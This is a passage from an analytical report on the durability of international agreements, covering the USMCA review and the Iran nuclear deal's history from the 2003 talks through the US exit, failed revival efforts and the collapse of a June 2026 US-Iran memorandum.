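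Uncertainty may also give the United States leverage. A firm that sells mainly to Americans can avoid the risk by building in the United States instead of Canada or Mexico. An administration that wants factories to move to the United States may see lost investment in Canada and Mexico as a benefit, even though American firms that rely on parts from those countries also suffer. This makes the clause more attractive to the United States than to its partners and gives it less reason to agree to an extension quickly.

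### When the signer changes course

The USMCA survived several changes of leader. López Obrador kept a deal that a rival government had negotiated. His successor, Sheinbaum, wants to extend it, as does Carney, who succeeded Trudeau. President Biden left the agreement in place for four years, which was easier because Democrats in Congress had helped to write its labor rules. President Trump refused to extend it, although he had negotiated and signed it himself.

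An agreement can therefore come under threat even without a change of government. A leader can change priorities, or decide that the other side would now concede more. Carney says the United States "fundamentally changed its trade objectives". Greer says the refusal uses the review as intended, to fix an agreement that is not working well enough. Both can be true, because governments can use a review of their terms to ask for better ones.

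The refusal did not break the USMCA, since Article 34.7 allows any party to decline. Canada and Mexico worry more about the tariffs, which undo much of the benefit of free trade while the agreement formally continues. Mexico had an early warning of this on May 30, 2019, six months after Trump signed the USMCA, when he threatened a tariff on all Mexican goods unless Mexico did more to stop migrants from reaching the US border. He dropped the threat eight days later, after Mexico agreed to send its National Guard to its southern border.

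## How a new government can leave: the Iran nuclear deal to 2018

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal, whereas it has only refused to extend the USMCA. The Iran deal, known as the JCPOA, took almost 12 years of intermittent talks, from the first European agreement with Iran in October 2003 to the final text in July 2015. President Trump ended American participation in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the main sanctions relief began. He did not need a vote in Congress or the consent of any other party.

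The dispute centered on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons contain about 90%, but the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment, and Iran considers it a right.

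### Two early deals, 2003 and 2004

In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, reported on secret Iranian facilities at Natanz. Its board gave Iran until October 31 to cooperate. On October 21 the British, French and German foreign ministers went to Tehran, and Iran promised to answer the agency's questions, accept wider inspections and suspend enrichment.

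Kerr, in *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal to Restrict Iran's Nuclear*, reports that the joint statement set no date for the suspension to begin. The two sides also disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran believed it could keep making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, as long as it did not enrich any, while the Europeans believed it had promised to stop making both. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, blames this ambiguity for the deal's collapse in less than a year. PBS (2004) reported that the three European governments later conceded they had made the deal too quickly.

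The negotiators were more careful in their second agreement, the Paris Agreement of November 15, 2004 (reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*). It listed the activities that Iran would suspend, including making centrifuge parts and converting uranium into gas. But the suspension was voluntary and would last only while the parties negotiated a long-term agreement, which was to provide "objective guarantees" that Iran's program was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment for good, which Iran had never accepted.

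Iran threatened to end the suspension in May 2005, then agreed to wait for a detailed European offer. In June Iran elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president, and many observers expected him to compromise less than his predecessor. On August 1, four days before it received the offer, Iran announced that it would resume converting uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion*.

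The change of president probably mattered little, though this looks like a new government abandoning its predecessor's deal. Iran had made its threat before the election and gave notice two days before Ahmadinejad took office. The supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had the final say throughout. The two sides had never agreed on whether Iran could keep enriching uranium, and any Iranian president would have faced that question when the European offer arrived.

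The failure of earlier talks made the next deal harder to reach. Secretary of State John Kerry later told a House hearing that Iran had about 163 centrifuges in 2003 and 19,000 by the time serious talks resumed. Meanwhile, the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions, the most sweeping in 2010. As Iran's program grew, a complete ban on enrichment became less realistic. President Obama said in 2012 that he would accept only a deal in which Iran ended its nuclear program, but the agreement he reached in 2015 let Iran keep enriching uranium within limits.

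### The interim deal and the final text

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013, and that November Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, installed no additional centrifuges, and diluted its uranium enriched to 20% or converted it for use as reactor fuel. The 20% material had caused particular alarm because producing it takes about 90% of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium. In return, Iran could bring home $700 million a month from its oil sales, but its oil exports could not grow.

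Talks on a full agreement began in February 2014. The negotiators missed deadlines that July and November and extended the talks both times. They announced a framework on April 2, 2015, and finished the text on July 14, two weeks after their final target date.

The interim deal stayed in force during these extensions, so Iran could not expand its program while negotiations continued. In Fearon's model, governments hold out longer when deadlock does them less harm, so the interim deal may have prolonged the talks. But most sanctions remained in place, which gave Iran a strong reason to reach a final agreement.

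The final text of the deal ran to 159 pages. Acton argues that it worked better than the vague deals of 2003 and 2004 because it was so precise. Disputes over what the terms meant ended both earlier deals, which supports his argument, but precise terms could not stop a government from leaving openly.

### The exchange in numbers

Iran accepted limits of different durations. The figures below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).

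| Subject | Before the interim deal | Limit under the JCPOA | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | About 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | Enough for as many as eight weapons if enriched further | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at the Fordow site | About 2,700 | 1,044, none of them enriching uranium | 15 years |

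Iran also had to redesign a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the US director of national intelligence in 2016, the deal lengthened this to a year. Iran put its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring, as Arms Control Wonk's *Iran Deal* (2015) notes, and did not have to destroy them.

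Inspectors monitored Iran's declared facilities and could ask to visit other sites they suspected. If Iran objected, it had to provide access within 24 days or be in breach of the deal.

In exchange, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions on January 16, 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. The American relief mainly covered secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran. Most rules barring Americans from trading with Iran stayed in place. The Security Council also kept restrictions on arms transfers for five years and a voluntary limit on nuclear-capable missiles for up to eight.

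The deal included a procedure, known as snapback, for bringing back the UN sanctions. If one of the six powers reported serious Iranian violations to the Security Council, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and the sanctions would then return. One government could therefore restore UN sanctions over the objections of all the others.

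Snapback protected the other governments against cheating by Iran, but Iran had much weaker protection if the United States changed its mind. Under paragraph 26, Iran could treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying, in whole or in part, but it could not force the United States to lift them.

### Why Obama chose a political commitment

Nobody signed the JCPOA, which describes what the parties would do as "voluntary measures" and has no terms on ratification. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes a letter in which the department told a member of Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The department argued that the deal's success would depend on inspections and the American ability to restore sanctions, and that its legal status did not matter.

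A more practical reason was that the administration lacked the votes for anything else. At the House hearing in July 2015, Representative Reid Ribble asked why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry, who had spent 28 years in the Senate, replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He cited a treaty on the rights of people with disabilities, which the Senate had rejected in 2012 despite his efforts.

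Obama also did not need Congress because existing laws let the president waive sanctions. As Weybrecht explains, Obama was in effect promising Iran that he would use this power. He could not make that promise for the next president.

### The senators' letter and the Review Act

On March 9, 2015, while the talks were still under way, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain in the Senate, perhaps for decades. The next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" a deal that Congress had not approved (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*).

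*Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* (Rome, 2015) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a "propaganda ploy" and said that revoking a deal would violate international law. The senators were closer to the truth, since the Obama administration treated the deal as non-binding. Their warning gave Iran a reason to expect the deal to be short-lived, but Iran agreed to it four months later. One likely reason is that Iran could reverse many of its own steps. With thousands of centrifuges in storage, it could rebuild much of its program if the sanctions returned.

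Seven Republican senators did not sign the letter, including Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and wanted Congress to review any deal formally. That May, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave it 60 days to examine the agreement. The president could not waive the sanctions during that time. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, he could no longer waive the main sanctions, and Kerry told the House that the entire deal would then die. But Obama could veto such a resolution, and opponents would need two thirds of both houses to override him.

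The Review Act thus required a two-thirds majority from the deal's opponents, whereas a treaty requires one from its supporters. On September 10, 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval and 42 voted against, leaving opponents two short of the 60 they needed to reach a final vote. Two more attempts failed the following week. In the House, a resolution approving the deal lost by 269 votes to 162, with 25 Democrats joining the Republicans (Davenport 2015, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*).

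Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal but failed to stop it, so it could go ahead. Several Republican presidential candidates were already promising to abandon it.

### How Trump left

Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws. Obama had revoked all or part of five executive orders, which a later president could reissue, and had waived the sanctions imposed by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* reports that each waiver lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute. A president had to keep renewing the waivers to stay in the deal, and could leave by letting them expire. NAFTA, whose tariff cuts had the force of statute, was much harder to undo.

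Trump left in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* traces:

1. The Review Act required the president to certify several things about the deal every 90 days, including that the sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's nuclear concessions. Trump declined to do so on October 13, 2017. This restored no sanctions, but it let Congress restore them through an expedited procedure. Congress did not act.
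2. On January 12, 2018, Trump renewed the waivers and said he would not do so again unless Congress and the European allies fixed the deal. He wanted immediate inspections at any site the inspectors chose, assurance that Iran would never come close to a weapon, no expiry dates and severe sanctions on Iran's missile program.
3. American officials negotiated with Britain, France and Germany over a supplemental agreement. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany visited Washington in late April and offered to work on the expiry dates, missiles and Iran's regional activities. A senior State Department official later said the talks "got close".
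4. On May 8, four days before an important waiver was due to run out, Trump announced that the United States would stop carrying out the deal and restore all the sanctions it had lifted.

The JCPOA has no withdrawal clause, so Trump did not have to give notice. European diplomats argued that the Security Council had made the deal binding by endorsing it in Resolution 2231. The Council used binding language to lift its own sanctions, but on the rest of the deal it only "calls upon" states to support implementation, and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates a legal duty. The Obama and Trump administrations both held that it does not. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part even in leaving a political commitment like the JCPOA, but no court required this.

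The United States could have tried to leave through the deal's own dispute procedure, and could also have used snapback to restore the UN sanctions. But it would have had to accuse Iran of breaking specific terms, and the evidence for that was poor.

### What inspectors and US intelligence reported

The IAEA had reported since January 2016 that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments, most recently in February 2018. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said in March that inspectors had visited every site they needed to see. Later that month Brian Hook, who was leading the American talks with the Europeans, told reporters that Iran was complying. Acton notes that Trump's director of national intelligence had reached the same conclusion three months before the United States left the deal.

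Iran's record was not perfect. Its stock of heavy water, which reactors of the Arak type use, twice exceeded the agreed 130 metric tons. The IAEA did not disclose whether it had asked to inspect any military sites, so outsiders could not tell how thoroughly it had tested Iran's willingness to open them. A week before the United States left the deal, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented documents about Iran's past weapons work. Trump cited them as a sign that Iran still wanted a bomb. The documents were better evidence of Iran's past work and possible aims than of a breach of the JCPOA.

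Trump mostly avoided claiming such a breach. In October 2017 he said that Iran was violating the "spirit" of the deal, and pointed out that the deal was supposed to contribute to regional peace. The phrase about regional peace comes from the deal's preface, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), where the parties wrote that they expected the deal to have this effect. Iran made no specific promise there about its conduct in the region.

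In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw lessons for AI agreements from cases including the Iran deal, and conclude that strong verification is essential. The American exit shows a limit of verification, because inspections can reassure a government that its partner is complying, but that government may still leave for other reasons.

### Why Europe could not replace the lost benefits

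Britain, France and Germany wanted to preserve the deal, and Rouhani said Iran would continue to comply if it still received the economic benefits. But those benefits depended on companies trading with Iran, and European governments could not order them to do so.

American secondary sanctions forced foreign companies to choose between doing business in Iran and in the United States. The American economy was about 40 times the size of Iran's, and most large companies needed banks that could handle dollars. A firm with significant American business had a strong reason to leave Iran, even if its own government encouraged it to stay. Smaller firms with no American customers could still struggle to find a bank willing to process their payments.

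The Europeans tried to get around this with INSTEX, a company that would let firms settle trade with Iran without sending payments across borders. *The international agreement that wasn't*, from cusfp, reports that INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical supplies, and attributes this to European reluctance to test the American sanctions and Iranian distrust of the scheme. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

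Six powers and the European Union had promised Iran sanctions relief, but most of its economic value depended on the United States. The other parties' continued support was therefore worth much less than it appeared.

### The arguments for and against leaving

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran would have a "surge capacity" of advanced centrifuges as soon as the first limits ended. Iran could then build a large enrichment program legally and be much closer to a weapon than in 2015. Defenders replied that Iran would still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept wider inspections, and that the United States could impose new sanctions or use force if Iran moved toward a bomb.

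The deal postponed the problem, as its critics said, but its main limits still had between about seven and 13 years to run when Trump left. The expiry dates alone were therefore a reason to seek a further agreement before the limits ended. Leaving at once made sense only if it would produce something better. Trump predicted that Iran's leaders would eventually want "a new and lasting deal". Acting early had some logic, because foreign companies would have invested more in Iran over time and their governments would have resisted new sanctions more strongly. But the case for leaving depended on a forecast that pressure would make Iran concede more, and Iranian officials insisted that they would never renegotiate.

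The expiry dates probably also made the deal easier to reach. Fearon argues that governments bargain harder over terms that will last. If he is right, permanent limits would have been much harder to negotiate. But the expiry dates later gave an incoming president an argument for leaving.

Critics also objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, while sanctions relief gave Iran more money for both. Representative Randy Weber told Kerry that the United States should also have demanded that Iran release American prisoners, dismantle every centrifuge and recognize Israel. Kerry answered that with such demands "there never would have been a negotiation". There was good reason to deal with the nuclear program first, because nuclear weapons would have made Iran's missiles and allies more dangerous. But under this narrower deal, Iran could comply fully and still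 do much of what its American opponents feared most.

Some members of both parties worried about the 24-day limit for inspections. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, said that work with uranium leaves traces that inspectors would find long afterwards. He conceded that other weapons work, such as tests of explosive triggers, would be easier to hide.

Corker told Kerry that Iran had "fleeced" him, while Kerry called the idea of a better deal "fantasy, pure and simple", according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*. Neither could prove what Iran would have accepted under more pressure. By 2018, defenders had two years of inspection reports supporting their case. Critics could dispute whether the deal covered enough, but they had little evidence that its nuclear limits were failing.

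### Would a Senate treaty have survived?

Critics also blamed Obama for the exit because he had avoided the Senate. Representative Scott Perry told Kerry that "maybe we wouldn't be in this situation" if the administration had used the treaty process. Schumacher likewise argues that the lack of congressional consent helped doom the deal.

The votes for a treaty did not exist:

| Route | What the outcome required | Position in September 2015 |
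|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators in favor, if all voted | 42 senators supported the deal |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses in favor | 58 senators and 269 representatives opposed it |
| Review Act | Opponents blocked from overriding a veto | 58 senators opposed it, nine fewer than needed |

The 47 senators who signed Cotton's letter were more than enough to block a treaty, so Obama's realistic options were a political commitment, a different deal or no deal.

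It is doubtful that any deal would have been acceptable to both 67 senators and Iran. Many of the senators who opposed the JCPOA wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and Iran had abandoned the 2004 deal rather than do so. If such a deal was possible, the need for 67 votes might have brought better terms by forcing Obama to bargain harder, because it would have narrowed what Putnam calls the American win-set. A critic could support this argument with Perry's point that Congress had modified some 200 treaties in the past.

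Even if the Senate had approved the deal as a treaty, Trump could probably still have left it, as earlier presidents left the Taiwan and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. In the Taiwan case, an appeals court found no example of a treaty that had stayed in force over a president's opposition. A notice period might have delayed his exit by some months. A treaty backed by 67 senators would also have faced less opposition in Trump's party, but that protection would have come from the senators' support, which Obama could not have won by choosing a different legal form.

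Repealing the sanctions laws would have constrained Trump more directly, because he would have needed Congress to restore those sanctions. He could still have imposed many others by executive order unless Congress had also limited that power. A little evidence suggests that needing Congress might have mattered. In October 2017 Trump gave a Republican Congress the chance to restore the sanctions through an expedited procedure, and it did not do so. But members may have been content to leave the decision to a president who could make it alone.

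## Why a broken agreement is hard to restore: Iran since 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on his own. Joe Biden, who succeeded him in January 2021, had promised to return to the agreement but could not do so alone. Iran had expanded its nuclear program, and its leaders doubted that the president after Biden would keep any new promise. Each government thought the other owed it something for the years since 2018, and opponents of the deal had gained influence in both countries.

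### Iran's breaches, step by step

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the United States left, while it waited for Europe to replace the lost trade. In May 2019 it said it would stop observing the limits on its stockpiles. On July 1 its stock of low-enriched uranium passed 300 kg, and a week later it began enriching to 4.5% instead of 3.67%, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline*. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it stopped accepting any limit on enrichment.

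Iran announced these steps, and it could have reversed the early ones within weeks, which suggests that it wanted to pressure the Europeans. Zarif, its foreign minister, denied that Iran was violating the deal. USIP reports that he argued Iran could stop performing some commitments because it had exhausted every other way of getting the sanctions relief.

Iran took its larger steps away from the agreement after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, was assassinated in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel, and the next month it enacted a law that ordered enrichment to 20%, more advanced centrifuges and less access for inspectors unless the United States dropped its sanctions (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021). Iran was therefore already enriching to 20% when Biden took office. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant.

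| | Highest enrichment level | Stock of uranium enriched to 60% | Time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the deal | 3.67% | None | About 12 months |
| September 2020 | 4.5% | None | 3–4 months |
| November 2021 | 60% | 17.7 kg | About 1 month |
| Early 2023 | 60%, with traces at 83.7% | 87.5 kg | 10–15 days |
| June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg | Probably under a week |

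These figures come from USIP's timeline, the Arms Control Association (2022), USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Progress*, Euronews (2025) and, for the last time estimate, the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The times cover only producing the uranium. In 2023 the top American general said Iran would need several more months to build an actual weapon.

### What Iran could not undo

Iran could still have reversed most of its breaches in early 2022. The Arms Control Association estimated that this would take about three months. Iran could have diluted its extra uranium or shipped it abroad, and dismantled the advanced centrifuges and stored them under seal.

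Iran could not unlearn what it had learned from running those centrifuges. The Arms Control Association expected this knowledge to shorten the 12-month warning time only slightly. It was more concerned about Iran's experience with uranium metal, which a country needs for the core of a bomb.

Inspectors had also lost information. In February 2021 Iran suspended the wider inspections and began withholding some of its monitoring data, pending an end to the sanctions. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The longer the gaps lasted, the harder it became for inspectors to establish what Iran had built and where it was.

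The deal's limits were also closer to expiring. The ten-year limits on centrifuges would have ended around the start of 2026, so a deal restored in the spring of 2022 would have preserved them for less than four years. Returning to the 2015 text would therefore have given the United States less than it originally offered. American officials wanted a "longer and stronger" agreement to follow, but because the United States had left the deal, Iran saw no reason to make new concessions.

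### The revival talks of 2021 and 2022

The two governments' first dispute was over who should start. In February 2021 Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said the United States must lift its sanctions before Iran returned to the limits. Biden refused to lift sanctions just to bring Iran back to negotiations. Each government thought the other should act first because each considered itself the injured party.

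Talks began in Vienna that April. Iran would not meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. FDD (2024), a think tank critical of the deal, counts six rounds by June, all with the government of President Hassan Rouhani. The negotiators drafted much of a text on how both countries would return to compliance.

Iran elected a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, on June 18, 2021. The sixth round of talks ended two days later, and talks did not resume until November 29. Iran's new chief negotiator, Ali Bagheri Kani, had attacked the JCPOA for years, and he asked for changes to the drafts. The 2013 interim deal had frozen Iran's program while governments negotiated, but no such freeze was in place in 2021. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from 6.5 kg in mid-June to 17.7 kg by November.

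The change of government delayed the talks by more than five months, but it probably didn't decide their outcome. Khamenei had the final say under both presidents, and the negotiators came close to an agreement in March 2022, when Raisi had been in office for seven months.

New demands then held up the text. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, wanted written assurance that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran, but it soon relented. Iran wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, off the American list of terrorist organizations, where Trump had put them in 2019. Iran considered the listing part of the damage that the United States had to repair. Biden refused because he considered removing them an extra concession, unrelated to the nuclear limits.

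The European Union circulated what it called a final text in August 2022. Raisi insisted that the IAEA also close its investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, and said that otherwise "talking about an agreement would be meaningless". That autumn Iran violently suppressed mass protests and supplied drones to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Both made a deal harder for Biden to defend, and the talks stopped.

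### The guarantee no president could give

Throughout the talks, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden could promise only what he himself would do, and in October 2021 he committed to staying in the deal as long as Iran complied. His successor could still use the sanctions laws, which only Congress could repeal. Even a treaty would probably not have stopped a later president from leaving.

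Biden did not have the votes in Congress for a deal with Iran. In February 2022, 33 Republican senators warned him that the next administration would probably tear up any deal the Senate had not approved as a treaty, perhaps as early as January 2025. A month later, 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would not support the deal under negotiation. Iran's foreign minister suggested that Congress could at least issue a political statement of commitment, but even that would have needed support from the deal's opponents.

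Negotiators and outside experts therefore looked for ways to reduce the harm to Iran if a later president left the agreement. One was to let Iran keep its advanced centrifuges in sealed storage instead of destroying them, so it could restart them quickly. Another was to give foreign companies time to finish their business in Iran before renewed sanctions took effect.

An example with made-up numbers shows how these substitutes work. Sanctions relief is worth 10 a year to Iran for ten years, and giving up its nuclear advances is a one-time loss of 40. A new US president may leave the agreement after three years.

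| Arrangement | Iran's net gain if the new president stays | Iran's net gain if the new president leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60 | −10 |
| Centrifuges in storage, which cuts Iran's cost to 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Two more years of relief for foreign companies | 60 | 10 |

Without protection, Iran should accept unless it thinks the new president is more than 86% likely to leave. But companies that expect sanctions to return will invest less from the start, which makes the deal worth less even while the current government keeps it. If relief is worth only 5 a year for the first three years, Iran should refuse if it thinks the chance of the new president leaving is above 64%.

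Both substitutes had drawbacks. Storing the centrifuges would also have made it easier for Iran to cheat, so the United States would have received less security in return for sanctions relief. The extra time for companies was itself an American promise, which the next president could break. The centrifuges were the more reliable protection for Iran because they would be in the country whatever the United States decided.

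The dispute over the guarantee was one of several left unresolved, so it can't fully explain the failure. But Iran's fear was reasonable, since Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

### How opponents gained strength

The American exit weakened the Iranians who had argued for compromise. Rouhani's government had accepted the limits and then lost most of the promised benefits. Rouhani opposed the nuclear law of December 2020, but parliament passed it, and it restricted what he could offer Biden. Raisi's victory is weaker evidence of a backlash, because the authorities had barred most of his serious rivals and turnout was the lowest of any presidential election in the Islamic Republic until then.

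American opinion on the deal split by party. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites polling in which 51% of Republicans supported leaving the deal and 84% of Democrats opposed leaving. Republican leaders were more united than their voters. Iran breached the deal after the United States left, but the breaches still gave the deal's opponents new evidence that Iran was dangerous.

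### Talks, war and snapback in 2025

Trump sought his own nuclear deal with Iran in 2025. American and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of talks in April and May, with Oman mediating. The main dispute was again enrichment, which the Trump administration wanted Iran to give up entirely. Iran still resented the American withdrawal in 2018. In a statement that Fortune (2025) reported at the end of May, Iran accused the IAEA of ignoring the withdrawal.

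Israel attacked Iran on June 13, two days before a planned sixth round of talks. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting ended two days later. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes badly damaged its enrichment plants but also left inspectors unable to track the uranium. Five months later the IAEA still could not verify the stockpile and had "lost continuity of knowledge" about it, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025).

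Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but only until October 18, 2025. They offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When Iran did not satisfy them, they triggered the procedure on August 28. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes in the Security Council on September 19, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on September 27.

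Snapback worked as its designers had intended, in that three governments restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. Enforcement was less certain, because Iran, Russia and China all called the procedure invalid. The expiry date also forced the Europeans to decide whether to use snapback, because after October 18 they could no longer have used it as a threat in negotiations.

The United States had lost the right to use snapback by leaving the agreement. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, nearly every other member of the Security Council replied that the United States no longer had that right.

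### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and Israel killed Khamenei. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and liquefied natural gas. After a ceasefire in April and two months of stalled talks, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on June 17. It formalized the ceasefire, reopened the strait and ended an American naval blockade, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

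Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the memorandum, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely. American officials had told reporters that the sanctions would be waived but not permanently ended, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). These waivers, like Obama's, were easy for a president to withdraw.

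The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal, unless both agreed to extend the talks. On June 22, mediators from Pakistan and Qatar announced a roadmap for reaching that deal, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say*. But negotiators spent the next round, which ended in Doha on July 1, on issues they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports.

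Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) sets out how the two governments disagreed about its terms:

| Term | American position | Iranian position |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: Iran uses its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Iran must help ships pass and not restrict them by force | The United States has recognized Iran's right to manage the strait |
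| Article 10: the United States waives sanctions on Iranian oil exports | Iran's actions in the strait justify ending the permission | Ending it breaches the memorandum |
| Article 11: Iran's frozen funds become available for use | The United States and Qatar control the money, which could buy American crops | Iran alone decides how to spend it |

Iran fired on ships that it said were using an unapproved route. The United States revoked the license for Iranian oil sales on July 7 and struck Iran. On July 8 Trump declared the deal "over", and American forces hit 90 targets that night. By July 13 Iran had declared the strait closed again and accused the United States of consistently violating its commitments. The memorandum had held for about three weeks, and both presidents who signed it were still in office.

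Attempts to replace it have failed. In early August, Becatoros, Magdy and Superville reported in *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (2026) that Iran and Oman had drafted an arrangement for the strait. The arrangement probably depended on the United States lifting its blockade of Iranian ports, which was in force again. The 60 days ran out that month without a final deal, as Iran's state-run Press TV acknowledged in *Islamabad MoU* (2026). In late September, the United States and Iran were discussing a phased agreement to reopen the strait and end the blockade, according to Reuters' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

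On November 3 a senior Iranian official said the two sides were still far from a deal (Hafezi 2026, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*). American officials were more positive, judging by the title of AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*. Six days later, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem 2026) reported Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another major round of fighting.

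The Iranian official also said that nuclear talks could start only after a settlement over the strait. In 2015 the strait was open, and its status was not part of the nuclear bargain. Now Iran can demand concessions for reopening it before discussing uranium. Any nuclear deal would also have to start by establishing what Iran still has. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring", with the enriched uranium unaccounted for.

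### Do precise agreements last longer?

The day after Trump and Pezeshkian signed the memorandum, Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, warned that its vague wording could make it collapse. Iran had promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program, a term the text did not define. Iran could, for example, dig out buried enriched uranium and call the work an environmental cleanup. The two governments had also agreed only "to discuss the issue of enrichment", much as the 2004 deal had left Iran's long-term program unsettled. An American official had told reporters that the two sides' understandings mattered more than the document, but Acton thought Iran would almost certainly ignore anything unwritten.

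Acton recommended the 159-page JCPOA as a model for the final deal. In return for such precision, Iran would demand an equally exact timetable for sanctions relief, and probably a larger nuclear program than the United States wants to allow.

The record of agreements with Iran broadly fits Acton's argument:

| Agreement | Text | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Key terms undefined | Under a year | A dispute over what Iran had suspended |
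| November 2004 | More detailed, but the final goal was unclear | About nine months | A dispute over Iran's right to enrich |
| Interim deal, November 2013 | Four pages with specific limits | About two years | The JCPOA replaced it |
| JCPOA, July 2015 | 159 pages | 28 months from the main sanctions relief to the American exit | The United States left openly |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | 14 points | About three weeks | Disputes over its terms, and renewed attacks |

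The interim deal suggests that a short text can work if its terms are specific. But five agreements are a small sample, and vague terms may result from deeper disagreement. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Center told Reuters that the memorandum's vagueness "reflected the difficulty of the issues". If the negotiators had tried to define who controlled the strait, they might have failed to agree, and the war might have continued. Acton himself thought carrying out the memorandum was far better than returning to war.

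The memorandum also failed over the strait before Acton's nuclear examples could matter. Article 5 was just as vague as the nuclear terms, so the failure still supports the general argument. Article 10 supports it less, because the promise to waive oil sanctions was fairly clear and the United States withdrew the license in response to Iran's conduct elsewhere.

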